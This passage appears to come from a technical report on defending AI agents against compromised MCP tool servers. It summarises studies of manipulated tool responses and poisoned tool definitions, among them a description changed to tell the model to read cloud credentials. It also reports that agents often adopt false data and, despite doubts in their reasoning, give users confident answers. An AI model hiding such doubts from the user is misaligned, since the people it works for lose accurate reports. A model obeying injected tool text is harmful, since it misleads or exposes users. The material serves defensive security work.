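The mean includes attacks that no agent could fully overcome, such as when the server returns an empty list and the agent has no correct answer to give. The benchmark counts an unavailable answer as disruption, so an agent that honestly reports finding nothing may still count as a success for the attacker. This probably explains much of the near-100% rate for service denial. The results for falsified content are better evidence about false prices, and they are also high. On average, entity spoofing succeeded in 90.6% of sessions, semantic reversal in 87.9% and continuous drift in 77.1%.

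The two variants that only tried to steal data mostly failed. Tool scope escalation succeeded in at most 11.4% of sessions with any model. Cross-tool lateral movement failed every time against GPT-5 but succeeded in 54.8% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, although the samples were small. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that theft succeeded less often than disruption because developers train models to resist commands in tool responses but not to question the data. The high success rates of the two mixed variants fit this explanation, since removing a privacy flag requires no command.

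Older models resisted data theft much less. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted attacks into tool responses for nine models of the GPT-4o generation. Attempts to obtain user data succeeded in 77.8 to 98.8% of cases. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the improvement, but the difference is large.

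All four domains in the 2026 benchmark involve reading information. No task ended with an order or a payment, so the 69.5% measures false answers rather than harmful actions. An agent that both compares prices and places orders would have no check between the two steps unless its developer had added one.

### The missing test of the honest phase

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the server's initial honest phase itself makes the agent more susceptible to later manipulation. They state that an agent can much more easily refuse the same manipulation on the first call, and they take the manipulation's high success rates as direct evidence for their view. Their experiment does not establish this, because it lacks a comparison on the same tasks with a server that manipulates responses from the start. They describe this setting (N = 0 in their model) but report no results for it. They varied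 N between tasks to avoid depending on one switching point, and they leave measuring its effect to future work.

A simpler explanation is that agents accept tool data from the first call. The best evidence is in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), where tools returned false data without an honest phase first. Agents carried a plausible false answer from web search into their final answers in 68.0% of cases. This shows that agents can accept false data without an honest phase, but the tasks differ too much from those behind the 69.5% measured with an honest phase to show whether that phase adds anything.

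An honest phase also helps an attacker because a review before installation finds nothing wrong, as with the early versions of `postmark-mcp`. But it lets the customer record honest responses, too. Rostamzadeh and colleagues propose a monitor, SHIELD, that uses these responses as its reference.

### When false data replaces a correct answer

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to support a false answer. A plausible version might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that summarised documents for the main agent. Each summary contained one false claim, such as that the Transformer, a neural network design, uses convolution instead of attention. The third tool ran the agent's code on 300 arithmetic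 problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

Yang and colleagues mainly measure the adoption rate, which is the share of runs with false content in which the agent used that content in its final answer. An agent can adopt false content without reasoning badly, because people give agents tools to supply facts the model lacks. They therefore also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

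| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

False search results changed more than half of the answers that the models otherwise got right. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered results. When the search results contained an absurd value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, agents adopted it in 12.6% of runs.

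Models were less likely to adopt errors that they could roughly check. They adopted false calculator outputs in 14.7% of runs when the sign was wrong, but in 56.3% when it was right. In web search, adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. A supplier's price is closer to a fact that changes quickly. The model's training data doesn't include today's price for VALVE-220, and 58.50 euros has the right sign and isn't absurd.

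Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. Adoption rates were 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. These figures are rough because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Stronger models appear to resist false data better than the average of the 14, but they still adopted it about half the time.

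Errors can accumulate when an agent uses one tool's output in a call to another. In a further test, six models looked up a fact and then used it in a calculation, as a purchasing agent does when it multiplies a price by a quantity. With uncompromised tools, they solved more than 98% of the problems. When both tools returned false data, accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from web search.

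Extra reasoning has an uncertain effect. Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen models with and without a reasoning mode, and both adopted plausible false data from each of the three tools less often with reasoning. Kraishan found that reasoning models remarked on faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. These results can both be true, because Yang and colleagues counted false final answers, while Kraishan counted what agents said after a fault. A model may correct for a bad value without commenting on it.

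### Doubts that do not reach the user

An agent may also comment on a bad value and then use it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning text of runs in which the agent's final answer repeated a plausible false value from the tool. In the arithmetic task, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs and wrote down the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%.

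These percentages may overstate how often the models doubted the number itself, because the researchers also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts in fewer than 15% of their readable runs, but OpenAI supplies only summaries of their reasoning, which could omit such mentions.

Users rarely heard about these doubts. Across web search and arithmetic, 4.2% of the final answers that contained false data included a warning that the tool might be wrong. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of the warnings. Without it, the rate was 1.5%. The purchasing agent's owner might therefore receive a confident report on the valve order even if the agent noted in its reasoning that 58.50 seemed high. Anyone who wants to use such remarks as a warning sign has to read the reasoning, which some providers don't make available in full.

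Agents also tended to make more tool calls when the data was false, especially in arithmetic. This is sensible in principle, but it achieved little here because the repeated calls also returned false data.

### When an agent does better without the tool

An agent that receives false data can perform worse than one that receives none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by varying only what the tool returned and keeping the prompt, available actions and number of steps the same. The tool returned the right evidence in one condition, no evidence in another, and misleading evidence every time in a third.

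On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with the right evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading evidence. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 100, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. GPT-4o, a more capable model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions, so it also did worse with misleading evidence than with none. Fact-checking tasks gave similar results.

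The misleading evidence in this comparison was text from the wrong pages, which is not quite the same as a false price. Some of the damage came from wasted effort. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight permitted steps, apparently because it kept searching for a useful page. Two other tests by Zhang and colleagues are closer to a dishonest tool server. When the search returned plausible but wrong pages on the same subject, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below its score without evidence. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 14% of school mathematics problems when its calculator's results were about 10% off, compared with 52% when the calculator returned no results and 83% when it worked properly.

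A single misleading result did much less harm. When only the first search failed and later searches returned the right evidence, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1. So an attacker who controls one of several machines behind a remote server may have less effect than one who controls them all, if the agent repeats its query and reaches a machine the attacker doesn't control. The purchasing agent has no reason to repeat its query, since one price is enough to complete its comparison.

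### Prompts and labels that reduce reliance

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the agent to be careful. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants asking them to check each tool result, but this did not change how often they noticed faults. Yang and colleagues tested three more specific instructions on six models, and these worked somewhat better. The first told the agent to compare the result with its own knowledge and the requirements of the task. The second told it to run a different kind of check if it found a conflict, such as a new search for contrary evidence. The third told it to report any conflict to the user.

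| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The percentages are adoption rates for plausible false data. The instruction to compare had the largest effect on web search and sub-agents, but it also made agents doubt correct data, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The instruction to verify did not change that accuracy. Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point, though its benefit varied greatly between models. On matched search questions, it reduced adoption by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and by only 0.3 for Gemma 4 31B.

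The follow-up searches in this test also returned false results, so an agent with access to an accurate second source might gain more from the same instruction. But the instruction might never take effect for the valve price. It applies only when a result conflicts with information the model has or can derive, and the price of 58.50 euros doesn't conflict with any.

Prompts seem to work better against missing data than against false data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* reports that adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. None of the nine production-framework prompts it examined contained such guidance. The sentence is easy to add and lets an agent report that a price is missing, but it does not help the agent recognise a false price.

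Reliability labels had a weak effect. Yang and colleagues marked search results as having low or high reliability and told the agents to take the labels into account. Adoption was 70.3% with the low-reliability label and 74.9% with the high-reliability label, compared with 75.4% without labels. When the agents received labels without the instruction, the average effect was not statistically significant. A compromised server would be unlikely to mark its own data as unreliable, so the host would have to assign the label from other evidence.

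Changing the model itself did not dependably help either. Training on pairs of good and bad reactions to false search results reduced adoption of those results by at most 4.7 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning on successful runs increased it by 12.1 points in one model. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate correct from false calculator outputs almost perfectly using the model's internal activations, even in runs where the agent had accepted the output. When they shifted those activations to make Qwen3-30B less likely to accept tool outputs, it adopted false results on 45 of 100 problems instead of 58. A stronger shift also ruined its answers to problems where the calculator was correct. These tests used arithmetic, where the model can estimate the answer itself, so they give little reason to expect a similar signal for an unfamiliar price.

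Reliably rejecting false data does not guarantee a good decision. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that sent each query twice and accepted the result only if the two answers had enough words in common. Otherwise, the agent received a message that the search had found nothing. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter accepted no misleading results, but the agent's score rose by only 0.5 to 5.9 points, depending on how many results were misleading. With Llama 3.1 8B, scores fell by 1.7 to 4.8 points. The filter would accept a false value, such as 58.50, if the server returned it both times.

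Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because rejecting a misleading tool result helps mainly when the agent can answer without it. They split the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them without any tool. When 70% of the results were misleading, the filter raised the success rate by 27.4 percentage points on questions the model could answer and lowered it by 1.3 points on the others. They treat this as suggestive evidence because the results did not consistently reach the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

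The purchasing agent has no such knowledge to fall back on. If it rejects supplier A's false quotation of 58.50 euros and continues with the remaining supplier, B, it buys at 52.00 euros, as it would have if it had believed the quotation. To save the 700 euros, it needs to get supplier A's real price from another source.

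## Detecting changes in tool definitions and schemas

A tool's definition normally changes only when its developer updates it, whereas its responses may change with every call. A monitor can therefore check that the definition exactly matches an approved copy before the agent calls the tool. This check will detect a new input that collects more information from the agent, a missing output field, or altered text that the model reads. It won't detect the false valve price of 58.50 euros if the server returns that price without changing the definition.

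### From tool list to alarm

The monitor can run as a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent's client and the tool server. It then checks the same list the agent receives. The monitor needs a full copy of each approved definition as well as the hash, so that it can show a reviewer what changed.

```text
tools = every page of the server's tools/list reply

for each tool in tools:
    text   = canonical_form(tool)
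    digest = SHA-256(text)
    saved  = approved[server, tool.name]

    if saved is missing:            hold the tool, report "new tool"
    else if digest = saved.digest:  pass the tool to the client
    else:                           hold the tool, show the difference
                                    between saved.text and text

for each approved tool missing from tools:  report "removed"
```

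The Model Context Protocol lets a server split its tool list into pages, so the monitor has to fetch every page. Because the list can also depend on the caller's permissions, the monitor should hash each tool separately. With a single hash for the whole list, a user's access to one extra tool would trigger an alarm for all the other tools.

Holding a tool means hiding it from the model and refusing calls to it until someone has reviewed the change. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) presents a proxy that does this for local servers. The proxy added about half a millisecond to each call.

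The canonical form prevents alarms about differences that have no meaning. Two JSON texts can list the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, and their hashes will differ. The monitor therefore sorts the field names, removes the spaces between elements and writes every number in one format:

```text
received:   { "type": "string",   "description": "Product code" }
canonical:  {"description":"Product code","type":"string"}
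```

The monitor leaves text inside quotation marks unchanged, since the model reads that text. It can sort the field names in `required`, because their order has no meaning. But a schema can also describe a list by position, such as price first and quantity second, and sorting that list would hide a swap of the two. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) sorts every list in a signed document about a server. This is safe for that document's short lists of hosts and capabilities, but it would not be safe for every JSON Schema.

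After a mismatch, the reviewer should see the changed lines:

```diff
- "description": "Current unit price and stock status of one product"
+ "description": "Current price per pack of ten and stock status of one product"
```

A person can judge this in seconds. Invisible characters reach the model even though the reviewer cannot see them, so the display should show them as codes.

### Which fields the hash must cover

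The safest rule is to hash the entire tool object and leave out a field only for a stated reason. For `get_price`, the hash covers the name, description, both schemas and any title or annotations. It excludes `ttlMs` and `cacheScope` because they belong to the list reply.

The hash must include descriptions nested inside the schemas. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that such a description can contain any text and that the model reads it. The supplier could leave the main description of `get_price` unchanged but change the description of its `sku` field to "Product code, followed by the buyer's highest acceptable price". A hash of the main description alone would miss this. The hash should also cover default values and lists of permitted values, because they influence the arguments the model sends.

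Some monitors have covered much less. The security scanner mcp-scan hashed only the tool's description in versions up to 0.4.5, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues widened a tool's input schema. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, keeps separate hashes for the description and the schema, so a reviewer can tell which changed. But its more detailed comparison covers only a tool's name, description, input parameters and list of required parameters, so it would not detect a supplier removing `as_of` from the output schema of `get_price`.

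A schema can also refer to a definition stored at another address. The hash then covers only the reference, so the definition can change without changing the hash. The *SchemaCaps* rule requires approval whenever a reference cannot be resolved, which is a sensible default.

The monitor's first baseline also needs deliberate approval. Microsoft's drift detector accepts the first definitions it receives as its baseline and reports no drift. The specification prescribes the same behaviour when a comparison fails, although other parts of it require every component to deny on error. An attacker who could make the comparison fail might therefore get an altered definition accepted as the new baseline.

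### What a schema comparison adds

Unlike a hash, a schema comparison identifies the affected field and can often determine whether the new schema accepts more data or less. Let S be the set of values that the old schema accepts and S′ the set that the new one accepts:

```text
S ⊆ S′   every value that was valid before is still valid
S′ ⊆ S   the new schema accepts nothing that the old one rejected
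```

Developers usually want a new input schema to accept everything the old one did (S ⊆ S′), so that existing calls continue to work. For security, S′ ⊆ S is the reassuring result, because the agent cannot send anything it could not send before. For outputs, S′ ⊆ S means that every response the new schema allows would also have been valid under the old one.

A schema change can be compatible with old calls and still be dangerous. Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine, added an optional `shell` input in version 0.1.35. Old calls still worked, but the agent could now choose which program interpreted a command, so a safety rule written for one interpreter might no longer be effective. Ameur and colleagues examined 580 compatible changes to input schemas and found that 412 widened some part of the input. At least 76 of the 580 added or widened an argument that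 determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

Software for comparing schemas makes mistakes. An existing library, jsonsubschema, missed 37 of 314 pairs in which the new schema accepted something the old one did not. Ameur and colleagues corrected one known error and added a search for counterexamples. Their checker then missed none but left 17 cases undecided. When a comparison is undecided, their proxy holds the tool.

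Newer schemas make changes harder to detect. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal, older clients may fail to validate input schemas that use keywords beyond `type`, `properties` and `required`. An older monitor could fail in the same way.

### Sorting changes by consequence

The purchasing company needs to know which changes could affect an order. The table lists six possible changes to `get_price`, with the severity that Microsoft's drift detector would assign to each.

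| Change | Example | Possible effect | Microsoft's severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optional input | `max_price`, the most the buyer would pay | The model fills it in, and the supplier raises its quotation to that limit | Warning |
| Wider input type | `sku` accepts a list of codes as well as a single code | Usually a convenience, though one call can now reveal a whole shopping list | Critical |
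| Wider output type | `price` can be text as well as a number | Numerical limits on the price no longer apply when it arrives as text | Not recorded |
| Removed output field | `as_of` disappears | The agent cannot tell an old price from a current one | Not recorded |
| Changed unit | The description now gives the price per pack of ten | Software that expects a unit price is wrong by a factor of ten | Info |
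| Reworded description | "Stock status" becomes "availability" | None | Info |

Microsoft's severities largely depend on whether a change breaks existing calls, which is useful for maintenance but a poor guide to false data. Agents usually notice the error from a broken call, but a changed unit produces a plausible number. Suppose the supplier honestly starts to quote 485.00 euros per pack of ten. The model may read the new description and divide correctly, but if it doesn't, it will buy from supplier B at 52.00 euros per valve and pay 700 euros too much. Even if the model divides correctly, a price limit or baseline that still uses the old unit will be wrong.

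Text changes are the hardest to sort automatically. Microsoft's specification classes a reworded description as "critical" in its fingerprint check and "info" in its drift detector. Neither label suits every case, and someone has to read the change, because it could be a corrected spelling or an instruction to ignore other suppliers. The specification also has the scanner update the version of the stored fingerprint after a mismatch. If an implementation replaces the stored hashes at the same time, the altered definition will pass the next check without anyone approving it.

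Stricter rules produce more questions for the reviewer. Ameur and colleagues applied four rules to releases of 39 servers published between January 2025 and September 2026. The counts cover tools that existed both before and after an update.

| When the monitor asks for approval | Questions | Changes it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, title or input schema | 2,004 | Only changes outside those fields |
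| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 | Reworded descriptions |
| Unless it can show that old calls still work | 617 | The 412 compatible changes that widened the input |
| Unless it can show that the input has not widened (*SchemaCaps*) | 645 | Reworded descriptions and narrower inputs |

The *SchemaCaps* rule triggers about a third as many requests for review as the strictest rule, but it ignores descriptions and output schemas, so it would accept the change to packs of ten. Ameur and colleagues designed it to stop a tool from gaining authority, which matters most for tools that run commands or send data. For `get_price`, where the danger is a misunderstood number, the company should review every change to the text or the output schema. Reviewing a narrower input, such as a limit on the length of `sku`, can usually wait because a rejected call is easy to notice.

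### Comparing schemas and validating responses

Schema comparison checks a tool's current schema against the approved one, usually when the client fetches the tool list. Response validation checks each reply against a schema. If the supplier's server keeps the approved schema but omits `as_of` from a reply, the reply fails validation, but the comparison finds no change. If the server first removes `as_of` from the schema, later replies without it pass validation against the new schema, and only the comparison reveals the change. The monitor should therefore validate replies against the approved schema until a reviewer accepts the new one.

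Validation can also reject replies from an uncompromised server. A developer's forum post, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, describes a fault in the server that comes with Apple's programming environment. The output schema of its `XcodeListWindows` tool required a `message` field, but the results contained no structured content. A client that enforced the schema would have rejected those results, though the post gives no sign of tampering. Clients could avoid this by skipping validation whenever structured content is missing, but an attacker could then evade the check by sending only text.

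Most tools have no output schema to validate against. A customer can write one from recorded responses, provided the replies have regular fields.

### How often servers and tools change

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Kraishan calls a change silent if a listing's description or destination changes while its identifiers stay the same. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently at least once. Most of these had a changed description, which occurred at least once in 36.4% of the 8,900 servers.

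In the same group, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine migrations and does not claim that they were malicious, but the registry offers no way to tell a migration from a takeover. The monitor should store the approved host name with the definitions and hold the server if the name changes. A client that has saved the old address would probably not follow the move until it looks up the server again.

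Repeated snapshots of the same registry show a much lower rate of change than Kraishan's figures. In the 89 days to 28 July 2026, 8.6% of 19,099 servers rewrote their descriptions. Much of the gap arises because Kraishan's percentages exclude servers with only one version, which have no earlier version to compare. The 3,242 servers that Kraishan counted as rewriting their descriptions make up 15.0% of the whole registry. Kraishan's data also cover a longer period, with up to eleven months of version history.

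The timing of observations probably explains some of the remaining difference. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers during the 89 days, which left many servers only a few weeks to change. Snapshots can also miss edits that publishers make soon after the first release, and among the servers that Kraishan found to have changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

Neither figure measures changes to tool definitions. The registry does not store them, and Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records. Each entry's description field holds at most 100 characters about the server as a whole. The supplier could rewrite every field of `get_price` without changing the server's registry entry. Kraishan also recovered 69,027 tool declarations from source code, but collected the code only once, so the declarations cannot show how often tools change.

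Ameur and colleagues provide the most direct figures on changes to tool definitions. They installed 604 releases of 39 local servers and requested the tool list from each release. Between successive releases, 2,004 definitions changed. The input schema changed in 1,197 of them, and only the text changed in the other 807. The updates also added 907 tools.

The rate varied greatly between servers. Official reference servers had 109 changed definitions in 337 updates, or about one for every three updates. Popular third-party servers had 1,895 in 228 updates, or about eight per update. Ameur and colleagues did not choose their servers at random and covered no remote ones, so these figures do not give a rate for MCP as a whole. They suggest, however, that a changed definition is much more likely to come from an ordinary update than from an attack.

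Hashing tool definitions takes so little computation that a customer can check every server for changes. Watching only the servers that have changed before would miss most changes. In the 89-day record, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most earlier description changes would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed later.

### What a version number can tell the reviewer

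A version number can help a reviewer separate updates from unexplained changes. The `get_price` definition has none. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding a version to every definition and checking it together with the hash. The combinations have different likely meanings:

| Version | Definition hash | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No visible change |
| Same | Different | An unannounced change, possibly tampering |
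| Higher | Different | Probably an update, which the reviewer should still read |
| Higher | Same | A new release that left the definition unchanged |
| Lower | Same or different | A return to an older release, perhaps one with a known flaw |

Bhatt and colleagues' procedure requires new approval if a tool's definition changes while its version stays the same. It also requires new approval for any higher version, without comparing the hashes. The customer's policy determines how older versions are handled.

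A version number supplied by the server is weak evidence of whether a tool has changed. One of the harmful releases of `postmark-mcp` still reported version 1.0.0. Bhatt and colleagues describe a hypothetical "Daily Wallpaper" tool whose operator adds code that searches the user's documents but keeps the version at 1.0 to avoid a new approval. An attacker could also raise the number so that a malicious change looks like a legitimate update.

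For a local package, the customer can take the version and file hashes from the lock file. For a remote server, the customer usually has to rely on what the operator reports. A higher version number can help the reviewer decide which changes to read first, but the monitor should not treat it as a reason to approve a definition.

### Whether clients ask for approval again

The Model Context Protocol does not require a client to ask for approval again after a tool's definition changes. Rashidi (2026) demonstrated this in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* with a tool called `list_dir`. The server first described it as a way to list files. When the client requested the tool list again, the description also included an instruction for the model to read the user's cloud credentials. The protocol did not require a new approval, and the result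 was the same with three Python server libraries.

Rashidi reports that the protocol did not force re-approval for any of the eight attack techniques tested. Only one of the eight changed a tool definition after approval, so the evidence about such changes comes from a single technique. Rashidi also used a purpose-built client, so the experiment shows what the protocol permits, but not how commercial applications behave.

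Ameur and colleagues surveyed products on 30 September 2026 and tested them with a server that changed its `read_file` tool during a session. The tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction on which files it could read and gained an input for an outside web address. The server also sent the standard notice that its tools had changed.

The official TypeScript and Python development kits sent the widened call without any check. Vercel's AI SDK did the same by default, although developers can turn on a function that reports changed tools. In the source code of VS Code, an editor with a built-in agent, approvals depend on an identifier derived from the tool's name, so they remain valid when the schema changes. Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that also match tool names. Ameur and colleagues could not determine what Claude Desktop or Cursor does. Cursor prompts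 the user after a configuration change, but a new schema does not change the configuration file.

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again. Three are development kits, which have no user interface and leave approval to the applications built on them, and a fourth is mcp-scan. The evidence about applications that people use directly therefore comes only from VS Code's source code and Claude Code's documentation.

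Many applications have no approval step to repeat when a tool definition changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of tools that can cause destructive changes, found no such step in 16 of 25 applications. An application that lets an agent delete files without asking the user is unlikely to ask about a changed tool description. A customer who wants this protection will probably have to add a proxy or turn on a check like Vercel's.

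### What a signature proves

Bhatt and colleagues propose that providers sign their tool definitions. The valve supplier would sign the name, description, version, permissions and both schemas of `get_price` with a private key, and the purchasing company would check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who took over the server but didn't have the private key could not alter the definition without invalidating the signature. The company would need to get the public key through a channel the intruder doesn't control.

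The supplier, or anyone who stole the key, could still sign a misleading definition. An intruder without the key could leave the signed definition in place and change only the code that looks up prices. The invented wallpaper tool has the same weakness. Bhatt and colleagues require a new signed version whenever a tool's function changes, but their published procedure compares only definitions. If the operator ignored the requirement and changed only the code, the procedure would not detect the change.

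They also suggest signing a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool. This could reveal a change to the service's fields or operations, but a tool can return a false price without any such change.

In Metere's system, the server publishes a small signed document that describes the server rather than its tools. The document gives the server's name, its publisher and the sensitivity of the data the server may handle. Before the first tool call, the host runs eight checks, including whether it trusts the signing key, whether the signature is valid, and whether the document covers the address it has reached. If any check fails, a strict host refuses the connection.

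The document contains no tool definitions, and Metere states that its guarantee applies only at admission, so a separate monitor has to detect later changes. The signed identity lets that monitor store the approved definitions under a verified server name. Without that identity, an impostor might get its own definitions recorded as the baseline.

Metere also gives each server a list of permitted tools, but the list identifies them by name, so an altered `get_price` would remain on it. The system had little to verify when Metere described it in June 2026, because public MCP servers did not yet publish the documents it checks.

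Signing a complete software release covers the code as well. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, explain that a valid signature shows who published the exact bytes but not what they do. They demonstrated this with a correctly signed tool that did its advertised job but also leaked data from earlier calls. A signed release could likewise contain code that returns false prices. With a remote server, the customer normally cannot check which release is running.

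### Changed answers under the same definition

Ameur and colleagues tested the limits of definition checks with a server that could send reports and deploy software. They used a script instead of a language model, which does not affect the result because the rules examine only the messages between client and server. Pinning the definition blocked all four attacks that required a schema change, while a rule that checked only compatibility with old calls blocked none. When the server changed its behaviour but kept the same schema, the attack succeeded under every rule, including pinning.

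The blind copies in `postmark-mcp` and the manipulated responses that Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested would have passed in the same way. The valve supplier's server can raise the price of VALVE-220 from 48.50 to 58.50 euros while `get_price` keeps its approved hash and a valid signature.

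## Comparing tool responses with recorded answers by hash

If a tool's answers change but its definition does not, a monitor can detect the change only by examining the responses. The method used for definitions, comparing hashes, does not work on whole `get_price` responses. Suppose the monitor requests the price of VALVE-220 while the server is believed honest and stores the hash of the response. The next honest response will have a different hash even if the price is still 48.50 euros, because `get_price` returns a new `as_of` time and `request_id` on every call.

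The method works if the monitor removes such differences before hashing and if the rest of the answer should stay the same. Unit conversions usually meet the second condition, but prices often don't.

### From response to hash

The monitor sends the tool the same input as before, rewrites the response in canonical form and compares the hashes:

```text
record, while the server is believed honest:
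    input = { "sku": "VALVE-220" }
    text  = canonical_form(call("get_price", input))
    store input, text, SHA-256(text) and the date

check, later:
    text  = canonical_form(call("get_price", input))
    if SHA-256(text) = stored hash:  report "same answer as recorded"
    else:                            show the difference from the stored text
```

As with definitions, the canonical form sorts field names, removes spaces and fixes the number format. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives exact rules for doing this with JSON. For example, 48.50 and 4.85e1 both become 48.5. Lists keep their order, because the order may be a ranking. An object may not contain the same field name twice. Without this rule, a response could have two `price` fields, and the monitor might hash one while the model read the other.

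The rules have two limits that can affect a monitor. They leave text characters as they are, so an "é" stored as one character looks the same as one stored as a letter plus an accent but gives a different hash. They also store numbers in a format that cannot represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,991. The last digit of a 16-digit product code sent as a number could therefore change without changing the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending such numbers as text.

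Responses need one more step, which is to drop the volatile fields. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a system that checks tools by comparing their answers with recorded ones. It drops twelve field names wherever they occur in a response, including `timestamp`, `request_id`, `nonce` and `date`, and rounds decimals to six places. The list does not include `as_of`, so the customer would have to add that name before `get_price` could ever match:

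```text
received:   {"sku":"VALVE-220", "price":48.50, "currency":"EUR",
             "in_stock":true, "as_of":"2026-11-30T09:14:05Z",
             "request_id":"r-7f31c2"}
canonical:  {"currency":"EUR","in_stock":true,"price":48.5,"sku":"VALVE-220"}
```

Chen and colleagues measured what happens when the list misses a name. In their test, the comparison had to tell the genuine tool from four impostors with the same description. When they added ten volatile fields whose names were on the list, comparing response hashes found the genuine tool in 95.2% of cases. When the names were not on the list, it did so in 8.3% of cases. This was below the 19.0% for random choice because every candidate mismatched and the researchers counted ties as failures. A comparison that measured how much of each response differed still succeeded in 95.0% of cases.

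The monitor also has to hash the copy of the data that the model reads. A Model Context Protocol proposal requires servers that return a list or a single value as structured content to also send it as JSON in a text block, so that older clients can use it. Because that block is a single string, the monitor has to parse it before sorting or dropping any of the data. It should check both copies, since a server can make them disagree.

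### Sorting the fields of `get_price`

A customer has to decide field by field what should stay the same. For `get_price`, the six fields fall into three groups:

| Field | Group | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| `sku` | Fixed | Include it in the hash, and check that it matches the request |
| `currency` | Fixed | Include it in the hash |
| `price` | Slowly changing | Compare it separately, and seek an explanation for any change |
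| `in_stock` | Slowly changing | Compare it separately, and expect more frequent changes |
| `as_of` | Volatile | Leave it out of the hash, but check that the time is recent and not in the future |
| `request_id` | Volatile | Leave it out of the hash, but check its format and that it is new |

If the monitor includes the price in the hash, the false 58.50 euros causes a mismatch, but so does a real increase to 49.90. Suppose the company watches 5,000 products and each price changes four times a year. It will get about 55 mismatches a day from an honest supplier, and one false price among them will look like the others.

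The company might be tempted to stop these alarms by treating `price` as volatile. The true and the false response would then have the same canonical form:

```text
48.50, price dropped:  {"currency":"EUR","in_stock":true,"sku":"VALVE-220"}
58.50, price dropped:  {"currency":"EUR","in_stock":true,"sku":"VALVE-220"}
```

When a false value appears only in a field that the canonical form drops, the hashes still match and the monitor reports no change. In tests by Chen and colleagues on data without added noise, turning the canonical form off raised the success rate from 95.2% to 97.4% and exposed 40 impostors that had looked identical to the genuine tool. Of these, 34 had deleted a date, cursor or ID field, and the other six had altered only such fields.

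Using one general list of field names to drop before hashing is risky because the same name can mean different things in different tools. In a price quotation, `date` may be the time of the reply, but in a delivery tool it may be the day the valves arrive. A rule that drops every `date` would hide a false delivery day. It is safer to list volatile fields separately for each tool, by their exact position in the response.

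An attacker can also hide text in dropped fields. A server could put an instruction to the model in `nonce`, which the model reads but the hash does not cover. The monitor can prevent this by checking that each dropped field has the expected form, such as a date or a short code, or by removing the field before the model receives the response.

### Hashing fields and passages separately

With one hash per field instead of one for the whole response, the monitor can report that `price` changed while `sku` and `currency` did not. For short fields, the customer might as well store the values themselves, which also lets the reviewer see the old price beside the new one. Hashing a price does not keep it secret, because a computer can try all 10,000 prices below 100 euros almost instantly.

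Separate hashes are more useful for long documents. The supplier's server might return a 40-page data sheet for VALVE-220 in which someone has raised the maximum pressure from 16 to 25 bar. If the monitor hashes each section, the reviewer can see that the mismatch is in the section on pressure limits. The monitor should divide the document at its headings. With fixed-length blocks, one word inserted near the beginning would shift the text in every later block and change all their hashes.

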